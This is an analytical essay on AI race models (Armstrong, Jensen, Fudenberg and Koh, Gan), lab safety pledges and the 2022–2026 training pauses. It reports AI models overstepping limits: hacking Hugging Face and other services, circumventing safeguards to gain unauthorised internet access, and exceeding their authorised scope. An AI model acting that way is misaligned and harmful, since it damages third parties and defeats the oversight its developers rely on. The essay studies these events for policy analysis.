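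Teams take more risks when they know more about capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones cut safety to stay in contention. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With full enmity, a team that leads by a tenth of a unit takes a tenth of the possible precautions. The table shows the results of the formulas for full enmity and *μ* = 2, where differences in capability matter more than before.

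| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of many teams is then likely to be capable enough to win without skimping on safety.

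The model doesn't represent calendar time, so it can't predict dates. It also lets each team choose only once, and it assumes that safety measures always make a team lose ground to its competitors, which wasn't true of the human-feedback training that made ChatGPT popular. But it explains why the amount of ground a lab will give up for safety might depend more on its lead than on its values.

### Cheaper chips and unequal rivals

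Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added a price for compute. Each developer buys some and divides it between performance *p* and safety *s*:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

*X_p* and *X_s* are the compute used for performance and safety, and *α* and *β* set how much each improves with more compute. *A* and *B* are constants. The exponent *θ* measures the safety tax, which is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

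When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and less safe if it is smaller. This is because doubling both kinds of compute changes safety by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). If *α* and *β* are both one half, safety falls to 71 percent of its original level when *θ* is 2 and rises by 19 percent when *θ* is one half. So if stronger systems turn out to be disproportionately hard to make safe, falling chip prices will reduce safety even if no lab changes its attitude.

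The three researchers also tried giving one developer cheaper compute than the other. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Subsidising the more careful developer usually helps if it is much more careful than its rivals, but often does harm if it is only somewhat more careful.

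That complicates the argument that a safety-minded lab should stay at the frontier. Anthropic would need to be far ahead of the others, or far more careful, to be confident that its extra chips made the race safer. But Jensen and colleagues found their equilibria numerically for particular settings, and nobody knows the real value of *θ*.

### When rivals can slow down together

When asked at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from that exchange and examines why coordination is so hard.

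Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), addresses the question in more detail. It models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and can respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety research. If either does, a disaster can happen, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a rate *β* with its rival's.

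If both firms pace (the paper's term for moving at the speed of safety research instead of racing), each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that paces alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*. Whether they race or pace depends on how the rate of disaster from racing compares with these two amounts.

| Danger of racing | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | race |
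| between the two amounts | race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| above (1 − *g*)*α* | pace, unless safety research is already far behind |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, and that 1.5 percent loss is enough to make it race. Two chief executives could both be sincerely worried and prefer to slow down, yet still race because neither trusts the other to slow down too.

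Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms keep new models hidden for a time *L* before release, a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone notices. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing may hold only if *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh see value in outside evaluators who work inside the labs, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, because they could reveal progress before release.

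This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found information dangerous. But a team that chooses its level of safety once can use information about a close rival only to cut safety further, while firms that meet every day can use it to check that the other side is keeping its word. The labs' situation looks much more like the second case.

In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, information doesn't always help. A firm that can quickly detect when its rival has stopped may be tempted to let the rival stop first. And if each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster.

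### Three racing labs and a common rule

In Li Gan's model, three labs go through the takeoff period, each choosing a research share, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Finishing earlier makes a lab more likely to win a commercial prize. With Gan's settings, a lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together.

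When the three labs race, each puts half its compute into capability research, and they finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that sets the research share to maximise their combined payoff, they take 69 months.

| Who competes, and how | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
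| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The research share in the last row looks like a misprint, but the pace equation confirms it. Solving for the share that gives 69 months,

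$$x = 0.5\left(\frac{2^{18/12}-1}{2^{69/12}-1}\right)^2 \approx 0.0006$$

or about one chip in 1,700. This is close to a ban on capability research. The labs finish at all only because the model lets their compute double every six months for nearly six years, a 2,900-fold increase. If compute doubled every 12 months instead, the same share would take 115 months. Since chip supply will probably grow more slowly than the model assumes, 69 months is better read as "several years" than as an estimate.

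#### Why the racing labs go so much faster

Under the common rule, the industry accepts another month of delay if it lowers the accumulated risk of catastrophe by at least 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percent, about 33 times as much. The lab counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds, which triples the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The other 7.5 percentage points come from competition for the prize. A month's delay worsens the lab's odds of winning, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5 percent, and this figure is tripled for the same reason.

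The share of the extra catastrophe risk that is due to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If the prize stops rewarding speed first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and the prize then accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Neither order is the right one, because the two causes multiply each other.

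| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Prize removed first | Prize removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% of the gap | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% of the gap | 20% | 44% |

Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose a 50 percent research share, which means the prize accounts for whatever part of that share the other motives don't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest strength can produce a 50 percent share, because impatience and shared danger alone push labs past it. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10 percent is below that limit, although it is not specific to a full-speed takeoff.

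#### What one lab can do alone

If one of the three labs gives up practically all of its capability research by adopting the 0.06 percent share alone, its rivals reduce their own shares only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. By the pace equation, the rivals finish after about 20 months, so the first arrival is delayed by two months, compared with 51 months if all three labs adopt the 0.06 percent share.

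A 51-month delay is far longer than the 13.7 months that a complete freeze on new chips would cause in the same model, so in principle people's choices could matter more than compute. But a single lab's culture and safety costs control only about two of those 51 months, and the rest depends on whether the labs can bind each other to slow down.

Going from two labs to three also brings arrival forward by almost ten months in this model, where each lab has its own supply of compute however many labs there are. The researchers who founded new labs because they didn't trust the existing ones may therefore have affected the arrival date more by adding a competitor than by anything they did afterwards.

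Stricter safety requirements can even speed up the race. When every lab has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the racing labs raise their research share to 75 percent and would finish in about 16 months. They take all of the extra compute from customers, whose payments don't count in Gan's model. Real labs need that revenue, so the result is hard to take literally, but it suggests that a lab may protect capability research by taking compute for safety from elsewhere if it can.

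### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's handling of its pause pledge fits these models well. In its first scaling policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader can likewise take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

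Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argues that labs should show restraint together. It proposes three measures, each of which has a role in the models. Outside evaluators working inside the labs would shorten the time in which a lab can cheat unnoticed, industry coordination on pace would be the common rule, and global cooperation between governments would deal with foreign rivals. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

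In Gan's model, general endorsements of a slower pace, like Altman's, would do little, because each lab would gain by speeding up again once the others slowed down. But labs in this model choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't punish a lab that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish cheating, and they sometimes sustain a slower pace without a contract. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether labs can see each other's internal progress, and at present they mostly can't.

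Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit these models perfectly, either. Nine months after dropping the pledge, it delayed a pretraining run by six weeks without waiting for anyone else to do the same. A delay that short is consistent with the incentives in the models, but the models don't predict it.

An agreement on speed would also have opponents outside the labs. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect today's leading companies and their profits. Competitors who agree to slow down look a lot like a cartel, and Gan notes that even regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

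#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent committee of the board then review the results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

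The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and no single way of testing. The accord also sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it leaves the race unchanged because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

That may be slightly too harsh, because the companies agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, which gives them more chances to build trust. But the accord doesn't require them to publish their audit results, so a lab could still train a much stronger model without its rivals finding out.

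#### Washington and Beijing

A government could impose a common rule that labs can't agree on themselves, but the American government doesn't want to. Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms for the industry as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing itself.

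Even a willing government might be too slow to keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello, while in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

China's government has concentrated on getting AI into use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to raise adoption of AI devices and agents above 70 percent by 2027. The government has also called for international cooperation on AI governance, but neither policy limits how fast Chinese labs may train stronger models. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported. The channel could make it easier for the two governments to trust each other later, but it doesn't slow any lab now.

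### How a follower limits the delay

A common rule among American labs does not bind labs in other countries. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by seven months on average since 2023, which is consistent with Amodei's upper limit of six to 12 months.

The leading open models, which anyone can download, are also Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is now nearly the same as the gap between Chinese and American ones. On the firm Artificial Analysis's combined index of benchmarks, the best open model in late September was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored 46 by Xiaomi's account. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. A gap in points doesn't translate directly into months of lag, and companies that tune their models to benchmarks can look closer to the frontier than they are.

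If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the world gets the next level of capability when the follower reaches it. The leader can therefore delay that level by at most the time between when it would have reached the level and when the follower does, which can be less than the current gap. In the pace equation, a lab with the same compute as the leader that enters the takeoff period nine months later finishes only about four months later, because compute keeps growing.

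Leading labs can delay longer if the follower has fewer chips. If a Chinese lab started nine months late and always had a tenth of the leader's research compute, in line with Scott Alexander's estimate, it would finish after about 35 months. American labs acting together could then delay the first arrival by at most 17 months, a third of the 51-month delay expected under the common rule with no foreign rival.

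*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a foreign follower to the same takeoff model. If the American labs adopt the 0.06 percent research share, the follower overtakes them after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until they finish, they need a share of at least 0.85 percent, and finishing then takes 47 months. The delay is still long, but it would add very little safety. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 72 percent, compared with 6 percent without a rival, and most of that risk comes from the follower, which hasn't slowed down.

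A more moderate rule, under which American labs put 5 percent of their compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 41 percent. About three quarters of that risk comes from the follower. Someone who wants to reduce the danger would therefore choose a much shorter delay than the longest one available. The follower limits how far the leaders can push back the date and also removes most of their reason to push it back that far.

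#### Do followers depend on the leaders?

These calculations assume that the follower would keep its pace if the leaders stopped. People who favour a slowdown reply that followers are fast partly because they read the leaders' papers, know which ideas work, and can train on the outputs of the leaders' models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that accusation, but OpenAI had made a similar one about DeepSeek a year earlier.

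If the reply is right, the gap in months is a poor guide to how long the leaders could wait. A follower can close most of the distance quickly by copying, but it needs its own research to get past the best model it has access to. By the pace equation, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then advance at about 32 percent of the leader's pace. If the leaders waited, they would lose their lead within months, but progress at the frontier would still be much slower than before.

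There is good evidence that followers copy leaders, but much less evidence that they need to. DeepSeek's low training cost came largely from its willingness to use an unconventional design, and Chinese labs publish their own methods. They also have many of the same incentives as American labs, including the hope of attracting capital by being first. The reply probably justifies adding some time to the 17 months, though nobody has measured how much of a follower's speed comes from the leader.

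Foreign competition also creates a conflict over secrecy. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, competing labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without an agreement, because no lab could get ahead by going faster. But foreign labs would read those findings too, and a leading American lab that hides its work to hold back China gives its American rivals more reason to race.

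## What the delays and pauses of 2022 to 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed or paused work on a frontier model several times, citing safety or security. Each case is a rough test of how much delay such a decision can cause. The table separates what the company stopped from what it kept doing, because a lab that withholds a finished model can still use it for research.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated reason | What rivals did |
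|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 to 2023 | public release | safety research with the model | nearly a year | caution about showing off frontier capabilities | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Mythos, February to June 2026 | general release | internal use, access for selected organisations | about four months | dangerous hacking abilities | narrowed Anthropic's lead |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | riskier RL environments, outside cybersecurity evaluations | other training, releases | several weeks | unauthorised actions by its models | OpenAI also paused some training |
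| OpenAI, August 2026 | RL on models meant for release | smaller training runs and evaluations | two weeks, longer for the largest run | securing its research systems | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | work on weaker models | no end date announced | a model got round internet restrictions | Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Google announced Gemini 4 |
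| GPT-6.1 Astra, October 2026 | release | sales of GPT-6 Astra | open-ended | the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Google and Anthropic released new models |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | pretraining of the next model | smaller-scale research, existing products | at least six weeks | better security and alignment | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

### Releases held back

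Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, that it wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It started releasing Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI had done much to narrow that gap by launching ChatGPT in November 2022.

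This case may have had the largest effect of the seven, even though nobody paused training. In the earlier model of the AI boom, starting the boom six months sooner would have brought later milestones forward by almost four months. If releasing Claude in mid-2022 would have started the boom, holding it back delayed later AI by more than any of Anthropic's training pauses has so far. But it is very uncertain that a release would have done this, because few people had heard of Anthropic, and ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI.

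Anthropic released Claude after a rival had put out a similar model, which left little reason to keep withholding it. Any lab that holds back a model to avoid speeding up the field can face the same situation, because the delay lasts only until another developer releases something similar.

In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos as too dangerous for the public and gave access only to selected organisations, because it was worried about what people might do with the model. This delayed the public's access to a model that already existed. An unauthorised group got in on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the company. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of its lead by waiting, so rivals' models must have come closer while Mythos was unavailable to most customers.

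OpenAI likewise had a working GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the planned October release. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If fixing that takes further training, the work could also delay GPT-6.1's successor by taking researchers and chips away from it.

### Training paused or postponed

OpenAI halted RL for two weeks in August, after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. The models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI used the halt to strengthen its research systems, test them for weaknesses and expand monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a company statement saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

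The hold on OpenAI's largest planned RL run ended on 28 August. It lasted less than six weeks, even if counted from 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably the attackers. OpenAI used the time to run smaller training jobs and evaluations, partly to collect evidence that its safeguards worked. Some of that work would have been useful for the large run anyway.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated task, such as finding a fault in a computer network, on which a model practises and earns rewards. Anthropic could keep training in its other environments, so the pause may have had more effect on which skills its models learned than on when the models were finished.

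OpenAI's pause in September was broader. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had circumvented security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI halted the affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Because the pause covered internal use as well as training, it could have slowed research the most of the seven cases, depending on how long it lasted. OpenAI announced the pause without an end date, saying it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

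Anthropic's latest delay applies to a training run that hadn't started. Amodei said the company would wait longer than six weeks if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes this delay along with other measures. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and limited internal use of one frontier model until it has done more testing. The limit on internal use is rarer, since it takes a tool away from the lab's own researchers.

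Anthropic used the time partly for security. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. The company is also setting up computing systems that protect model weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These systems should reduce the need for a similar delay before the model after next.

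More than 100 technical employees at Anthropic are moving from pretraining, RL and inference to safety and security work, after dozens moved earlier for the indefinite future. These transfers could outlast the six-week delay, but they probably matter less. If the three teams had 1,000 people between them and the lab's pace were proportional to the square root of that number, losing 100 people would slow Anthropic by about 5 percent. At that rate, it would take more than two years to lose six weeks.

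### Accidents and choices

Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed security failures. A company with no interest in the long-term dangers of AI might also stop work after its agents had broken into other businesses, if only because of lawsuits and regulators. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a failure of control can delay a lab's work, but weaker evidence that worried researchers or a cautious culture can.

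Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence for the influence of culture, because Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. But the motive was partly commercial. Anthropic said in its October prospectus that the delay was meant to protect against theft, which any company with valuable trade secrets would want. Amodei added alignment as a reason in his November essay.

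Anthropic also chose a convenient time to pause. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), points out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. He also thinks American labs have made it harder for Chinese companies to copy their models. If he is right, Anthropic risked less by waiting in November than it would have a few months earlier. That would explain why it slowed down without an agreement, even though a company has little reason to do so in theoretical models of races between labs.

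The explanation works less well for Google. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents. The article also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gaps, Google could use those six weeks to overtake a lab that delays.

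### Whether the pauses slowed measured progress

GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the trend since September 2024. The index therefore shows no slowdown up to Astra's release.

This is a weak test of the pauses, though. By 7 August Astra was far enough along for OpenAI to warn about its hacking abilities, so much of its training must have come before the August pause. It also came out before the September pause and Anthropic's pretraining delay, so neither could have affected its score.

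Most of the delays are also too short to detect in the index. The index rises 14 points a year, so a two-week pause of the whole frontier would hold it back by about half a point. Epoch AI has changed the score of one older model, OpenAI's o1, by nearly that much from one edition of its tables to the next.

A rough calculation shows how much data it would take to notice a delay. Assume that the scores of new frontier models typically differ from the trend by 2 points in either direction, and that we count a slowdown as detected when the average shortfall is twice its standard error. If a delay costs *d* points, the number of new models needed is

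$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2}{d}\right)^2$$

| Delay to the whole frontier | Points lost | New frontier models needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | about 55 |
| Six weeks | 1.6 | 7 |
| Four months | 4.7 | 1 |

With a new frontier model every two months, a six-week delay would take more than a year to detect and a two-week delay about nine years. The 2-point scatter is a guess, and the calculation makes delays easier to detect by assuming that the trend would otherwise have stayed the same and that every leading lab was delayed equally. If one lab pauses and another releases a better model, the top score keeps rising.

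#### Why the latest delay can't show up yet

A pretraining delay affects public releases only months later. If pretraining takes three months and further training and testing take another three, a run that started in mid-November 2026 would produce a public model in mid-May 2027, and one that started six weeks later would produce a public model at the end of June. The delay would lower the public frontier only during those six weeks, and only if no rival had released a better model by then.

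Anthropic can also keep releasing models it has already trained. Several new models finished training between July and October, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after its prospectus disclosed the delay. Customers could therefore keep getting new models at a steady rate for months after a lab stopped pretraining.

The separate pause on general releases would normally show up sooner, but it would not have shown up by the end of November. It had lasted at most three weeks when Amodei announced it, and Anthropic had also gone three weeks between releasing Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September without announcing a pause.

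RL comes later in development than pretraining, so a pause in RL should affect releases sooner. OpenAI's August pause is therefore the most likely to have had a visible effect. But OpenAI shelved the next model it had planned to release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause would have delayed it.

A delay would show up earlier in a lab's internal measurements, but even these are imprecise. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before. If the company had made no progress for six weeks of that year, the figure would have been about 1.7, which is well within the estimate's uncertainty.

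### What would have happened without the delays

Safety decisions can delay the training and release of AI models. Known halts and postponements of training have mostly lasted between two weeks and a couple of months, and labs have held back finished models for four months or more. Both companies say that waiting hurt them commercially. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost".

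Nobody knows when the same models would have appeared without the delays and pauses. Large projects often run late anyway, because chips arrive late or a new method fails at scale. If Anthropic's data centre or training data wouldn't have been ready until December, a six-week postponement for safety delayed pretraining by only a few weeks. A pause can also cause a longer delay than its announced length, because a lab that stops for two weeks may need another two to get its systems running properly.

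Labs can also shift work instead of stopping it. Amodei says that Anthropic hasn't paused its smaller-scale research, which will let it make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If that research recovers two of the six weeks, the net delay is four weeks. Better experiments before a large run might save more than two weeks by preventing an expensive mistake, though Amodei doesn't expect them to make up the whole delay.

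Archimedes, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, suspects that the pause is part of a normal cycle and sets Anthropic back little. The company may have just finished pretraining several models and be ready to spend the next six weeks on their later training anyway. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 people to safety work, which makes this explanation less likely, since a company that only wanted to move on to the next stage would have kept its RL staff where they were.

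If a lab uses the time to improve existing models, the delay can slow pretraining more than it slows the development of capabilities, because much recent progress has come from RL. Postponing a pretraining run slows capability development more when researchers have nearly exhausted what they can get from the current base model than when they have just started working with it.

The release delays also lack a comparison. OpenAI might have lost more customers by selling a GPT-6.1 that exceeded its instructions than by withholding it, so a company concerned only with profit could have made the same decision, perhaps a few weeks later.

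### The waiting period Amodei wants

Amodei's November essay is mainly a proposal for legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. He also wants a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement and a rule that could block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities. The law would apply only to labs at or near the frontier.

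Amodei still opposes a general halt to AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI can't be built safely. His opposition to a general halt matters for judging his conduct, because a company that keeps releasing models while postponing one training run is doing roughly what he proposes.

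The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The wait would give humans time to study each model before it helped build its successor.

The rule restricts a lab more as the cycle gets faster. If every generation of models has to wait *W* days before it can help build the next, at most 365/*W* generations can build on each other in a year. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted on its own, allows up to 26 generations. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. Labs don't produce 26 generations a year today, so Anthropic's wait doesn't limit its current pace, but it would if AI reduced the time between generations to a few days.

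A waiting period doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. A lab allowed only four steps a year has more reason to make each one large, and its researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. The essay's separate rule on thresholds would have to deal with large steps.

Critics object to both the short wait and the longer one. Global News notes that 14 days is well below what Amodei recommends for everyone, and links this to investor pressure on labs. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. A lab that waited 90 days alone would be at a disadvantage to rivals that used their new models immediately. That is an argument for a law, but it also shows how little Anthropic is willing to do alone.

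Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to giving a regulator so much power. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects rules for frontier labs to favour companies that can afford many lawyers.

Anthropic's lobbying raises another doubt. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill the company had promoted in Congress became public in October. The draft would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. But in November, Amodei wrote that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law.

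The two proposals may reflect a change of mind within six weeks, or a difference between what Anthropic asks for in public and in private. Amodei's essay names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit. So far, Anthropic is the only company known to have adopted such a wait, and it can change the length at any time.

### Whether outsiders can check the dates

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the pretraining delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. The company also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough.

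The best reply is that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

Anthropic filed the prospectus before November began, so it can't have invented the delay after missing its November date. But managers could have known in October that the run would be late for ordinary reasons and decided to use the spare time for security. A truthful filing doesn't rule that out, because the run could have been late for both reasons.

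Tech Trenches also sees a pattern of Anthropic's warnings coinciding with product launches and fundraising. The November essay came 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The writer admits he can't prove anyone timed the announcements. Anthropic launched products or raised money so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have fallen close to a launch or fundraising event.

Jacob Young, who also commented on StanislavKrym's post, thinks an employee would expose the company if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Hundreds of people at Anthropic must know roughly what its largest clusters are doing, and some of its staff have criticised AI companies in public. That makes an outright lie risky, but exaggeration less so, since an employee may not know whether the November date was ever realistic.

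#### What evaluators inside the labs could establish

In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". They would report incidents and check whether a lab keeps its commitments. He pointed to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

METR's review of Anthropic ended on 29 October, so METR couldn't confirm that the company held off pretraining until January. An evaluator who stayed through the winter could compare internal plans from before the decision with when the run started, and check how the reserved chips were used in between. That would mostly answer Archimedes' question of whether the work stopped or merely moved.

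The same evaluator could check the 14-day wait by looking at which research jobs used the new model. Tech Trenches complains that no outsider is known to do this and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety and which as capability. An evaluator could see from the logs when a job ran, but would find its purpose harder to judge. For example, a project that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment work and also produce a better coding agent.

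Evaluators also can't reconstruct what a lab would have done without safety concerns. They can verify that an internal plan gave a date in November, but the engineers who wrote it may have already thought that date unrealistic. And the public learns only what evaluators are free to publish. Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from METR's report, and a company would want to keep its training schedule from competitors.

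After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". If labs agreed on their dates and rules in advance, evaluators could check them against a fixed standard, and a company couldn't choose its baseline afterwards.

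OpenAI has the same problem, and says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared standards and limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

OpenAI also plans to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, according to NDTV Profit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and the company calls it the closest thing it has to an IQ measure for models. Regular figures for unreleased models could reveal a long stall in pretraining months before it affected a release. But OpenAI would calculate the figures itself, and they would capture little of what models gain from reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August.

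## What other technologies show about caution and cost

It is too early to know what the recent AI delays changed, but scientists and governments held back several other technologies decades ago, and historians can say fairly precisely what stopped, for how long, and who could make others comply.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

By 1973 biologists could join pieces of DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, known as recombinant DNA. The bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared they might accidentally give it genes that cause cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 eleven leading researchers, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until the risks were better understood.

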